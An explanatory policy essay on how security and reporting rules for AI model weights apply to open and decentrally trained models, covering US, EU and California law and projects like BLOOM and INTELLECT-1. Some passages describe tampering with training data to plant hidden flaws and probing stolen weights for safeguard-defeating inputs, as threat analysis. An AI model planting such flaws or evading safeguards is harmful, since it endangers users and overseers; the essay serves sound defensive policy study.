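# Applying AI Security Rules to Open-Source Models Without a Single Owner

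## The 2024 reporting proposal and the objection it raised

Governments want to know how well the developers of powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models protect them against theft and tampering. They have mostly written their rules for a single company that trains a model on its own machines and keeps the result. But sometimes several organisations or many volunteers build a model together and then let anyone download it. In 2024, the US proposed collecting security reports from AI developers. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* that it is often unclear who "owns" or "possesses" the model in an open-source project.

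### Weights, training runs and open models

An AI model of this kind is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, which a computer combines with a user's input to produce an output. A training run is the computation that sets the weights. Software gives the model a piece of data, measures the error in its output, adjusts each weight slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Further training of a finished model, called fine-tuning, works the same way and usually costs far less.

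Training a model is expensive, but copying it is easy because the weights are files. Anyone with all the weights and enough computing power can run the model and change it. A developer therefore has to worry about failures of integrity, where someone might tamper with the data, code or weights and leave a hidden flaw in the model, and failures of confidentiality, where someone might copy the weights without permission.

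Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, whatever else its makers keep private. "Open-source" properly also requires the freedom to use, study, modify and share the model, together with the materials needed to do so, but many people use the term loosely for both. Both terms describe how a model is released, not how many parties made it. A single company can train a model privately and then publish the weights, and in that case it is clear who held them before release.

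### What the Bureau proposed to ask

The proposal began with Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023. Section 4.2(a)(i) of the Executive Office of the President's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) directed the Secretary of Commerce to demand regular information from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as broadly trained, general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be made to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security. Helping non-experts to build biological weapons was one of its examples. Among the subjects on which companies had to report were these two:

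- their current and planned training of such models, and the safeguards, both physical and digital, that protect "the integrity of that training process" against capable attackers;
- "the ownership and possession of the model weights", and the physical and cybersecurity measures that protect those weights.

A further item covered red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which took on the job, sent a mandatory survey to likely developers in January 2024. In September it proposed a rule, published in the Federal Register (2024), that would make the reporting permanent and that repeated both questions almost word for word. The rule's legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information about industries that matter to national defence. The Bureau reasoned that hostile actors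 might disable or manipulate a model, so the government had to learn which models were secure enough to build into defence products.

The proposal required any "covered U.S. person" to notify the Bureau if they conducted a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or planned to within six months. (An operation is one elementary calculation, such as an addition; the Bureau counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two.) Possessing a computing cluster also required notification if its machines were linked by data-centre networking faster than 300 gigabits a second and it had a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations a second. A cluster running at that peak would complete 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days. Volunteers' computers joined over ordinary internet connections would not meet the networking condition, so only the training-run trigger matters for a project of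 that kind.

Once a developer had notified the Bureau, the Bureau would send its questions, and a series of deadlines began:

| Step | When due |
| --- | --- |
| Notice of covered activities planned for the next six months | 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January |
| Answers to the Bureau's questions | 30 calendar days after receiving them |
| Corrected version of an incomplete filing | 14 calendar days after the Bureau's notice |
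| Answers to follow-up questions | 7 calendar days, with extensions on request |
| Statement that there is nothing to report | Each quarter, for seven quarters after a notice |

The proposal only required developers to report. It listed no controls to install and set no minimum level of protection for weights or training runs. As written, a developer could comply by truthfully reporting that it had taken no security measures, and one with excellent security would still break the rule if it ignored the 30-day deadline. The Bureau said the answers would help it judge whether the government needed to act, so a security standard might have followed later.

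The proposed rule defined "company" to include "any other organized group of persons", and gave academic institutions and research centres as examples. But the operative paragraph put the reporting duty on a "covered U.S. person", which meant a US citizen or permanent resident, anyone located in the United States, or an entity organised under US law. A loose international collective would probably not be such an entity, but each of its American members would be a covered person individually. Whether any of them had to file would depend on who "conducts" the training run, a word the Bureau did not define. Its meaning is clear when one company trains a model, but not when two hundred contributors each supply some computing power, data or code to a run that none of them directs alone.

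### The objection, premise by premise

The Center for Data Innovation, which belongs to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, filed its comment in October 2024. It supported the collection of data on the US AI industry in principle. Its complaint about open-source models takes up three short paragraphs, and the argument in them runs roughly as follows:

1. A report on the "ownership and possession" of weights presupposes an owner or possessor whom one can identify.
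2. Some open-source projects have nobody of that description, because people develop the models collaboratively and without clear ownership.
3. Many contributors work informally or across borders, and they are "not equipped to handle" the administrative and legal work of tracking ownership and security measures.
4. Centralised reporting could therefore put people off taking part, slow development and limit the sharing of improvements.

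The Center concluded from this that the Bureau "should consider adjustments of reporting for open-source models" that would still provide the necessary security oversight. It did not specify any adjustments. An exemption, a simpler form, or a rule that one member of a project reports for everybody would all fit this recommendation but have very different effects.

The first premise is only partly right. The duty to notify the Bureau depended on who conducted a large enough training run, not on who owned the model. Ownership came up afterwards, as a subject in the questionnaire, and a regulator could use an answer such as "nobody claims title, and these forty people hold copies." The premise is right about an earlier practical problem, since somebody has to know the facts and send the answer.

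The Center's second premise was vague about how common such projects are. The Center wrote that open-source models are "sometimes" developed without clear ownership and, a sentence later, that ownership is "often" unclear. It named no project and cited nothing. The premise may well be true of some projects, but the comment does not show how many of them could train a model anywhere near the threshold.

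The third premise is plausible for individuals, but by the Bureau's own figures, the proposal would not have required any spare-time contributor to report in 2024. The Bureau estimated in the Federal Register that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds, all of them "well-resourced technology companies", and it put the total burden at 5,000 hours a year. Split among 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or eight weeks of full-time work, which is more than a spare-time contributor could take on.

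The comment's two main recommendations are also in tension. In the first, the Center urged the Bureau to replace the computing threshold with a trigger based on a model's measured performance, because a capable model trained with less computing power could be the more dangerous one. The rule would then have covered smaller training runs if their results were good enough. Those are the runs a collaborative project is most likely to manage, so this change would have made the problem raised in the second recommendation more common.

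### Two other readings of the same rules

Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, made a similar objection in its comment. It wrote that many open-source projects "may lack a specific owner or controlling entity" and that their members may be spread around the world. It asked what obligations an American software developer would have to the Bureau if they contributed in their free time to a large open-source AI project that eventually crossed the threshold. The developer might not know who started the project, where the founder lives or what the other contributors plan to do next, and would probably have no explicit control over it.

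This version of the objection is stronger because it holds even though ownership did not trigger the reporting duty. The developer in the example is clearly a covered U.S. person. But it is unclear whether the developer "conducts" the training run, and the duty to give notice of runs *planned* within six months requires knowledge that a peripheral contributor lacks. Mozilla separately asked the Bureau to explain when an idea becomes a plan. It wanted guidance for such cases and a framework, ideally developed with groups such as the Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open-source AI. It did not ask for an exemption either. It also pointed out that a project may meet that definition fully or be only partly open, so a single category of "open-source" reporting would cover very different projects.

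Mozilla also made a point that the Center did not, that the Bureau's cybersecurity questions were "clearly tailored to companies with private code bases". It asked how they would apply where weights and datasets are already public. It added that openness can improve security because outsiders find and report flaws. This is a fair point about flaws in code and in a model's behaviour, but it is less relevant to theft, since nobody needs to steal weights that are available for download.

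A year earlier, on the day after the order appeared, Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani were less concerned. In *What the executive order means for openness in AI*, they looked for provisions that would make it impossible to publish weights, chiefly licensing (only approved companies may build advanced models) and liability for what users do with a model, and found neither. They wrote that the reporting requirement was "not a deal breaker" for open models because every open model released by then fell well below the threshold of 10^26 operations. They also noted that the order made no exception for open models and that the threshold might change.

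Their analysis also narrows the Center's objection. After a model's release, other people can cheaply fine-tune it into one that behaves very differently, and Narayanan and colleagues observed that these altered versions would not need registering. They meant this as a weakness of the registry, but it also means that a large part of informal open-source work, in which people modify weights that somebody else has published, would have stayed outside the rule. The objection would still apply to the shared training of a very large model from the start. No such case existed in 2023, but a threshold fixed in absolute numbers tends to cover more projects as computing gets cheaper, and the Bureau itself expected the number of covered persons to grow.

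Other commenters wanted more reporting. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, asked the Bureau to expand the quarterly reports to include an up-to-date overview of each developer's safety and security practices.

### What became of the proposal

President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, and the proposed rule seems to have lapsed with it. A tracker lists the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) as a proposed rule, with no effective date or final rule. It is unclear whether the Bureau formally withdrew it. The Defense Production Act remains in force, so a later administration could presumably propose a similar rule.

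The present federal approach is mostly voluntary. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation" that would stifle innovation (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the order invites companies to give the government 30 days to examine a new model before they share it with other trusted partners. Officials decide which models qualify by testing their cyber capabilities, which is close to the performance-based trigger the Center had wanted. The same report notes that the administration also went further and required the AI company Anthropic to suspend access to one of its models.

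As of early December 2026, the federal government has not revived the two questions as a reporting requirement. A House bill of June 2026 would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous capabilities, as PYMNTS reported in *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Anthropic has also circulated a draft bill, which Baker Botts described in November as one of several competing proposals before Congress in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The Commerce Department issued a binding rule in November, but the rule covers chip exports, as Johnson (2026) explained in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*.

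In September the leaders of six technology companies signed an accord with the president on internal controls and audits. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) classes the accord as voluntary. At a meeting on 3 December the signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to aim for an independent board committee to conduct a first compliance review by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A project without a legal owner has no board that could form such a committee.

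The question remains because the EU's AI Act imposes binding security duties on the providers of the most capable models, and California, Illinois and New York have enacted their own AI safeguards, as Business Today noted in *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. Under such laws, an authority must decide which person or organisation in a shared project has to comply, and it cannot rely on volunteers.

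## What the security requirements protect before and after release

Mozilla asked how the Bureau's cybersecurity questions would apply to a project whose weights and datasets are already public. The answer depends on what each requirement protects and how far along the model is. A project that plans to release its weights may still have much to protect before then.

### Integrity, confidentiality and the machines

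A developer may not notice an attack on integrity, which might change only a few documents in the training data, a line of the training software, one contributor's update or some of the finished weights. It may not notice a breach of confidentiality either, because a thief who copies the weights leaves the original in place. An intruder can also steal a disk or tamper with a server, and a hostile government can seize the chips. Physical break-ins are often a means of theft or tampering, but they can also stop the training run.

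*AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), held in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, is a US export rule from January 2025 that no longer applies. It set unusually concrete protections for approved data centres abroad. Operators had to treat the weights of the most advanced models as highly sensitive for confidentiality, integrity and availability (whether authorised users can access the data when needed). Server areas could not have windows. The site needed either a guard patrol at all hours or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response, and the weights had to be stored on devices that no other organisation used.

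Operators also had to limit how fast data could flow through every connection to the weights. If the limit was high enough for the whole model to be copied out within six months, the connection had to be a narrow interface for specific tasks, such as running or fine-tuning the model. A model with 500 billion weights at two bytes each is a one-terabyte file, which can be copied in six months at about 63 kilobytes a second. An ordinary home connection is much faster, so a shared run in which contributors regularly download the current weights could not have met this condition.

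A single company can serve all these aims with the same locked building. In an open project, they can conflict. Publishing the training data and code gives up confidentiality but helps integrity, because outsiders can check them for tampering. Keeping copies of the weights in many places makes it harder to destroy or quietly alter them all, but easier to steal one.

How much protection is enough depends on who is attacking. Much of the vocabulary for this comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, which the research organisation RAND published in 2024. It defines five security levels by the strongest attacker that a developer could probably keep out:

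- SL1: amateurs;
- SL2: professional hackers making an opportunistic, moderate effort;
- SL3: organised cybercrime groups, and insiders;
- SL4: routine operations by the leading state hacking organisations;
- SL5: the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, takes a similar approach without fixing a level. Under the final text of July 2025, reproduced in *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), each signatory sets a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it means to withstand. The signatory later reports how its measures compare with standards or guidance, and the Code gives RAND's report as an example. But RAND's levels are mainly about theft. A developer could protect its weights well enough to keep a state from stealing them and still train them on unchecked data.

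### From raw data to a public download

What needs protecting changes as a model takes shape:

| Stage | Integrity | Confidentiality | Machines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data preparation | Documents that someone has planted or altered | No weights exist yet, though some of the data may be private | Storage servers |
| Training | Data, code and updates | The current weights, which grow more valuable as the run goes on | Every computer in the run, often for months |
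| Checkpoints | A copy that someone has edited, from which training then resumes | Each copy is a working model | Backup disks and remote storage |
| Evaluation | The test results, and whether the tested version is the one that goes out | The finished weights, including any version without safeguards | The testers' computers as well as the developer's |
| After release | The official download, and the next version | Nothing for the published version | Servers that host the files or train the next version |

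A stolen checkpoint is worth more the later it is taken in the training run, and one from the first week is nearly useless. But tampering with the training data can do damage from the first day, and the developer may then spend months training a compromised model. A rule that phases in protection as the model becomes more capable therefore suits confidentiality better than integrity.

The last row applies only to models whose weights the developer publishes. If a company instead sells access through a website, users send and receive only text, and the weights stay on the company's servers. There is then as much to steal after the commercial release as before it.

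### Whether there is anything to steal

An open project might object that most of the security requirements would cost it money and protect nothing, since it plans to give its weights away and so has nothing for anyone to steal.

This is right about secrecy after release. Before release, however, the project only intends to publish, and someone who takes the weights then gets them before the developer has finished testing the model and before anyone else has had time to prepare. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the official version of the export rule, gave the need for time to prepare as one of its reasons for slowing the spread of advanced models. Officials wanted to understand each generation and develop safeguards before the weights spread worldwide.

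A responsible developer also can't be sure that it will publish a model's weights until it has seen the test results. Under the Code, a signatory goes ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it has to reduce them, if necessary by keeping the model off the market. Zacherl's copy of the Code lists staged access as an example of a safety measure, which can mean not offering the weights for download at first. If the weights leak before the developer has seen the results, it loses the choice of whether to release them. A company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers, but the Bureau of Industry and Security pointed out that once weights have been diverted, it is difficult to stop them from spreading further.

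The size of this risk depends on how likely the developer is to change its mind. Let *q* be the probability of a leak before release, and *w* the probability that testing would have led the developer to hold the model back. Let *H* be the harm if such a model gets out anyway, and *h* the harm from early access to a model that was going to come out in any case. The expected harm from a leak is then

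*q* × [*w* × *H* + (1 − *w*) × *h*].

For a developer that would publish whatever the tests showed, *w* is zero and only the head start matters. The "nothing to steal" argument is then nearly correct, though the reason is not reassuring. A project that publishes every checkpoint during training is in much the same position, because there is little to steal at any moment and the project has mostly given up the chance to stop. The argument is much weaker for a project that tests seriously and is willing to withhold the model. In a shared project, withholding also requires somebody with the power to keep the model from the other participants.

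Publishing a model's weights removes the need to keep them secret but makes it more important that nobody has tampered with them. If someone plants a flaw during training, everyone who downloads the model gets it, and so may people who use versions that others have fine-tuned from it. A company that runs the only copy can repair it for all its users at once, whereas an open project can publish a corrected version and ask people to switch, but the old files keep working. Mozilla was right that openness lets more people look for problems, but reading code is much easier than finding a hidden behaviour in billions of numbers.

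### How the law draws the line at release

Article 55(1)(d) of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, lists this among four duties on providers of the most advanced models, which at the time meant those trained with more than 10^25 operations. Recital 115, in the Act's explanatory preamble, calls for protection throughout the model's life where appropriate, and neither it nor the Article ends the duty at release. The recital mentions accidental leaks as well as theft, and suggests securing algorithms, servers and datasets along with the weights.

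Commitment 6 of the Code covers the model and its physical infrastructure, and is meant to keep the risks from unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft at an acceptable level. Signatories apply their security measures to a model "until its parameters are made publicly available for download or securely deleted", as quoted by Zacherl. The duty therefore continues if a signatory only offers the model through a website or promises to publish it later.

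Both end points can be hard to apply. A developer that abandons a model has to delete it securely, which requires knowing where all the copies are. A company can manage this with good record-keeping, but in a project with many contributors, the duty would presumably continue if one forgotten checkpoint remained on somebody's disk. Publication is unclear when a developer releases a model trained to refuse dangerous requests but keeps an earlier version that refuses nothing. Commitment 6 refers to the parameters of "a model" without specifying whether these versions are one model or two. The practical difference may be small, since anyone with the public weights can try to train the refusals away, but the unpublished version would save them that work.

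The end point applies when the weights "are made" publicly available, without specifying by whom. Read literally, it would end the developer's duty to protect the weights even if a thief posted them online. That makes sense for secrecy, which is already lost. But the developer may still be running the same model for its customers, and it still matters that nobody alters that copy.

The security provision in California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, refers specifically to unreleased model weights. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it secures "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". This covers both integrity ("modification") and confidentiality ("transfer"), and it includes insiders, so it is clearer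 than Commitment 6 about tampering. It does not set a minimum level of security. It also applies to few developers, because they must have models trained with more than 10^26 operations and annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates.

SB 53 does not define "unreleased", but its security clause is about weights, so the sensible reading is that weights remain unreleased until outsiders can obtain them. Elsewhere, the law requires developers to publish a model's "release date" when they deploy it, and deployment includes making the model available to others for use. If "unreleased" followed that meaning, the security duty would end for the companies' most valuable models as soon as customers could use them through a website.

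In AGORA's copy of the law, a critical safety incident includes unauthorised access to, modification of or removal of any frontier model's weights, released or not, if this results in death or injury. Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. This probably adds little for published weights, because downloading them is not unauthorised and an open licence normally permits people to modify them. It could still apply if someone broke into the site that hosts the official files and replaced them with a harmful version.

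The export rule drew the line at publication too. It required a licence to send the weights of a closed model abroad if the developer had trained it on more than 10^26 operations. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) lists three exclusions:

- weights that the developer has published;
- closed models built on published weights, if the extra training took no more than 10^25 operations or 10 per cent of the training operations, whichever is higher;
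- closed models less powerful than the most powerful published one, measured by the number of operations used in training.

Under a separate clause, the data-centre conditions could not be read as preventing anyone from intentionally publishing weights, data or code. A developer could therefore need a licence to send its weights to one foreign laboratory but not to publish them worldwide. The Bureau of Industry and Security defended this by arguing that the best open-weight models were less powerful than the best closed ones, and it cited the economic and social benefits of open models "for now". The essay *The Open Weight Paradox* argues that the exemptions made the rule largely symbolic. That is fair for open models, but the rule still put a strong presumption against exporting unpublished weights above the threshold to most countries. The Bureau believed that no existing model met the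 criteria, so any effect would have come later.

A shared project's model would have counted as closed until its weights were public, whatever the participants intended. If its training had passed 10^26 operations and contributors in several countries were exchanging checkpoints, some of those transfers might have needed a licence or an exception.

The question never arose, because in May 2025 the Bureau announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). It also promised a formal notice and a replacement. AGORA now marks the rule as defunct. The present administration seems similarly lenient toward open models. Its voluntary framework for reviewing new models apparently leaves out open-weight models, according to Tech Brew's *The White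 House sets open weights free*. This claim is based on a leak, because the White House does not plan to publish the framework.

### The capability exemption, with two models

Commitment 6 also exempts a model if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" whose weights anyone can download. This exemption applies regardless of how the developer intends to release its own model, and the downloadable model can be another developer's.

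Suppose that a foundation has published a model called Alder, and that a consortium of universities is training one called Birch, whose weights are not public. Both will be large enough to fall under Article 55. Their scores on three tests, out of 100, are as follows:

| Test | Alder (public) | Birch, halfway through training | Birch, finished |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General reasoning | 70 | 52 | 66 |
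| Finding software vulnerabilities | 60 | 41 | 57 |
| Biology | 55 | 38 | 60 |
| Average | 61.7 | 43.7 | 61.0 |

Halfway through training, Birch is worse than Alder at everything, so the consortium does not have to apply Commitment 6 to it. The finished Birch has a slightly lower average than Alder but is better at biology, and Commitment 6 gives no method for comparing models with different strengths. Birch is still exempt if the comparison is based on the average, but if it has to be inferior in every capability that matters for risk, it lost the exemption at some point in the second half of training.

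The second reading is better. According to a recital in the Future of Life Institute's copy of this part of the Code, the *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories should interpret every commitment in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. A thief interested in biological weapons would gain something from Birch that Alder could not provide, and would not care about the average.

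On this reading, the consortium has to notice when Birch overtakes Alder. The lighter tests that the Code already calls for at set points during development could show this. But by then the consortium has prepared all its data and done half the training without any duty under Commitment 6. It can still start guarding the weights in time, because the earlier checkpoints were not worth stealing, but it is too late to have guarded the data from the start.

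### When somebody publishes a stronger model

Suppose the foundation releases a new version of Alder that scores 75 on all three tests. Birch becomes exempt the same day, although nobody has changed it. Every other unreleased model weaker than the new Alder also becomes exempt. One can object that this lets the least cautious developer in the world set the level of security for everyone else. The developer of the strongest open model may be outside the EU's reach and may have published it without much testing. As the best open models improve, the duty shrinks to the few models still ahead of them.

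The reply is that guarding the weaker models achieves little. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack can download the new Alder for free, whereas stealing Birch would take considerable effort and yield a worse tool. Any harm came from releasing Alder, and securing Birch does not undo it. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned in much the same way when it left models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations uncontrolled, because such models were already in use worldwide and controls would have been ineffective.

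I think the reply mostly succeeds for misuse by thieves, provided the models are compared capability by capability. Measuring by computing power, as the export rule did, would be less reliable. The Bureau noted that closed developers have private techniques that get more capability out of the same amount of computing, so a model trained on less could still be the more dangerous one. The reply also leaves out a smaller risk to people who rely on Birch, which Alder's existence does not reduce. If Birch runs a public service, someone with a stolen copy can search it at leisure for inputs that defeat its safeguards, then use them against the service.

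The number of models the exemption releases from the security duty depends on the capability gap between open and closed models. The NTIA, a US government agency that advises on telecommunications policy, recommended in 2024 that the government monitor this gap. In a statement included in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code, the experts who led the drafting of the security chapter said they assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under these duties. They also cited estimates that hundreds of models could exceed 10^25 operations within a few years. Unless the Commission raises the threshold, most of those models will probably be weaker than the best open one. The exemption would then do much to limit the security duty to frontier models, which gives the EU a further reason to monitor the gap.

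The reply does not work for integrity, because someone who sabotages a model wants to affect the people who use it, not to acquire its capabilities. A second-rate model can have many users because it is cheap or good at a particular language. If hospitals use Birch to summarise patients' notes, a hidden flaw in Birch is just as harmful whether or not a better model is available for download. Yet the exemption removes all of Commitment 6, including the measures that would have kept a saboteur out.

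An exempt model is still subject to the rest of the safety and security chapter, so its developer has to test it, report serious incidents and take suitable safety measures, such as cleaning the training data, an example given in Zacherl's copy. These steps could catch some tampering, but the tests mainly cover dangerous capabilities and behaviour and might miss a well-hidden flaw. The exemption is also in the Code, not the Act. CSET writes that regulators will presume that a developer who follows the Code complies with the Act, but according to the Code itself, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A provider that left an exempt model unprotected against tampering could therefore still be held responsible under Article 55(1)(d).

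After release, the remaining weak point is the download. A developer can publish a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file, so that users can check that their copy matches the original. This takes almost no effort and catches any change made to the files after the hash was calculated, but not changes made during training. Commitment 6 has ended by then, and SB 53's security clause covers only unreleased weights, so neither requires the developer to publish a hash.

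## How models are trained by many parties and who holds the weights

A rule that protects unreleased weights needs someone who holds them and can guard them. When one company trains a model, the company fills that role. When many parties train a model together, the weights may be on one supercomputer or on every contributor's machines. In the newest designs, no contributor has all the weights.

### Distributed and decentralised training

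Training a large model takes many processors, which developers have usually kept in one building because they have to exchange data constantly. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) describe two alternatives, which they think policy debates often conflate. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates a run across several distant sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In decentralised training, a community supplies the computers and no central entity coordinates the run. Both depend on the same methods for coping with slow connections.

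Distance alone changes little for a security rule, because a company that trains at five sites still decides who gets into each of them. In a decentralised run, however, the weights are on machines that belong to other people.

Kryś and colleagues give INTELLECT-1, a language model from 2024, as their example of decentralised training, but it doesn't quite fit their definition because the start-up Prime Intellect organised the run. They accept that no training protocol was fully decentralised at the time. A network may still have a single server that merges everyone's updates, or an organisation that assigns the work and monitors the machines. All the shared runs described below had an organisation behind them, so "decentralised" describes who owns the computers more accurately than who is in charge. Usage also varies. *Beyond A Single AI Cluster*, a 2025 survey of the field, calls both kinds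 decentralised and treats Meta's Llama 3 as the corporate kind.

### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | Data | Code | Full weights before release | Release decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One company trains privately, then publishes (Llama 3) | The company | The company | The company | The company |
| A consortium uses one computing centre (BLOOM) | Members collect it, and the centre stores it | Members write it, largely in public | The engineers with access to the centre's machines | The consortium, through its organisers |
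| Each contributor has a full copy (INTELLECT-1, Covenant-72B) | Mostly public datasets, of which each contributor takes a share | The coordinator, who may publish it | Every active contributor | The coordinator officially, but any contributor could publish |
| Contributors have split weights (Pluralis-8B) | A public dataset | The coordinator, who may publish it | No contributor, but possibly the coordinator | Whoever can assemble the parts |

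Usually, a single company trains an open model and releases it. Meta, for example, trained the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, on about 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips and then published the weights. In *A Third Path Protocol Learning*, the start-up Pluralis objects that outsiders cannot see the training data, copy the training code or take part in building the next version. Pluralis has a rival approach to promote, but it is right that leading open models mostly depend on rich companies giving their weights away.

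BigScience, a research workshop of more than a thousand people, trained BLOOM on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer near Paris. The company Hugging Face coordinated the workshop, which published the 176-billion-parameter model in July 2022. BLOOM's licence forbids some uses, so the model is open-weight but not open-source in the strict sense.

Kryś and colleagues classify training runs by how many parties supply computers and at how many sites, which leaves out how many people work on the data and code. Hundreds of people shared that work for BLOOM, yet the weights were in one computing centre with its own staff and access controls. The Center for Data Innovation inferred directly from collaborative development that possession is unclear. In a project like BLOOM, the machines that need guarding are easy to find, even though it may be hard to say who owns the model.

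Projects that share computers also differ in how they admit contributors. Prime Intellect approved INTELLECT-1's contributors in advance. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run with "permissionless" participation, in which anyone with suitable hardware could join without approval.

A training run with open membership can still screen and expel machines. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) also describes its run, Pluralis-8B, as permissionless, but a central service operated by Pluralis could test each newcomer's hardware and connection, check that its software was unmodified and require it to authenticate. The service then issued short-lived credentials, so Pluralis could expel a machine by refusing to renew them. Pluralis set the conditions for joining but did not pick the participants, as it would have under admission by approval.

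### Low-communication training, step by step

In ordinary training on many processors, each group has a copy of the model, works on different data and shares its corrections after every step. Kryś and colleagues give an example in which a step takes 4 seconds and sharing the results over the internet takes 60, so the processors spend 6.25 per cent of the time on training.

Low-communication methods share the results much less often. The best known is DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023. It works in rounds:

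1. Every contributor starts the round with the same complete set of weights.
2. Each one trains its own copy on its own share of the data, for perhaps 100 or 500 steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each one subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with. The difference is its update.
4. The contributors exchange their updates and average them.
5. Everyone applies the averaged update to the starting weights. All the copies are now identical again, and the next round begins.

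If *θ* stands for the weights at the start of a round, *θ*ᵢ for contributor *i*'s weights after local training and *k* for the number of contributors, the averaged update is

Δ = (1/*k*) × Σ(*θ* − *θ*ᵢ), and the new weights are *θ* − *α*Δ,

where *α* sets the size of the step. Suppose that one weight starts at 1.00 and that three contributors end the round with 0.90, 0.94 and 0.86. Their updates are 0.10, 0.06 and 0.14, which average 0.10, so with *α* = 1 everyone continues from 0.90. DiLoCo adds momentum, which gives more force to a change that persists over several rounds.

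In the example from Kryś and colleagues, the processors share results every 500 steps. They train for 2,000 seconds for every 60 seconds of communication, so they spend 97 per cent of the time training.

Projects also shrink the updates. In INTELLECT-1, contributors shared results every 100 steps and sent each number in 8 bits instead of 32, which together cut traffic by a factor of 400. In Covenant-72B, they sent only the 64 largest changes in each block of 4,096. Each change took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block took 896 bits instead of 131,072, about 146 times less. Sharing only every 30 steps reduced traffic further.

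These savings make the model slightly worse than one trained continuously, because the contributors' copies drift apart while they work separately and then have to be averaged. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) that using eight copies instead of one does as much harm as a 1.5-fold cut in computing power. Its crude extrapolation suggests that 10,000 copies would need six times as much computing for the same result.

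The last step is the important one for confidentiality, because it leaves every contributor with a complete, working and up-to-date model after each round. A model with 72 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 144 gigabytes, so a contributor could keep it on a portable drive after leaving the project.

### Runs in which every contributor had the model

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, for 42 days in October and November 2024 on one trillion tokens (fragments of text, typically a word or part of one). Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024) count 30 independent providers of computing power in *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*, although at most 14 machines, each with eight H100 chips, took part at once. The machines were spread over three continents and each trained alone for about 38 minutes between synchronisations, which took a median of nearly eight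 minutes when the whole network was involved.

A newcomer downloaded the whole model from a machine already in the run, usually in 30 to 60 minutes, while the other machines waited. The acknowledgements list companies such as Hugging Face alongside contributors with names like "@oldmankotaro" and "kiteman". A regulator with only this published list would not know where to find some of the people who had the weights, though Prime Intellect may well have known who they were.

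INTELLECT-1 was a modest model, scoring 37.5 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. Meta's first Llama models, released in 2023 and trained on the same number of tokens, scored 35.1 per cent with 7 billion parameters and 46.9 per cent with 13 billion. The run was mainly a test of whether the training method worked, and it did, except once when four of the twelve active machines dropped out together. The organisers, acting as coordinator, decided to go back to an earlier checkpoint.

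In 2025, Prime Intellect's next run, INTELLECT-2, instead used reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning of QwQ-32B, a finished model that Alibaba had published. In this training, a model attempts many problems, software scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Most of the computing goes into generating attempts, which machines can do separately with little communication. Epoch counted more than 800 machines in the run, and those generating attempts used four times as much computing power as those updating the weights.

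A machine still needs a full copy of the model to produce attempts. In a later experiment, Pluralis' *RL Post-Training on Macs*, every participating Mac downloaded about nine gigabytes of new weights every few minutes. Counts of "training" machines could easily miss these widely held copies. Counting machines also overstates the number of parties. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) names 18 contributors of computing power in its acknowledgements, though the list may be incomplete.

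Kryś and colleagues mention a later evaluation in which INTELLECT-2 did worse than the model it started from. They think it is unclear whether the decentralised method caused this or whether reinforcement learning of this kind has wider problems. The starting model's weights were already public, so someone who stole INTELLECT-2 could have gained only what the extra training added.

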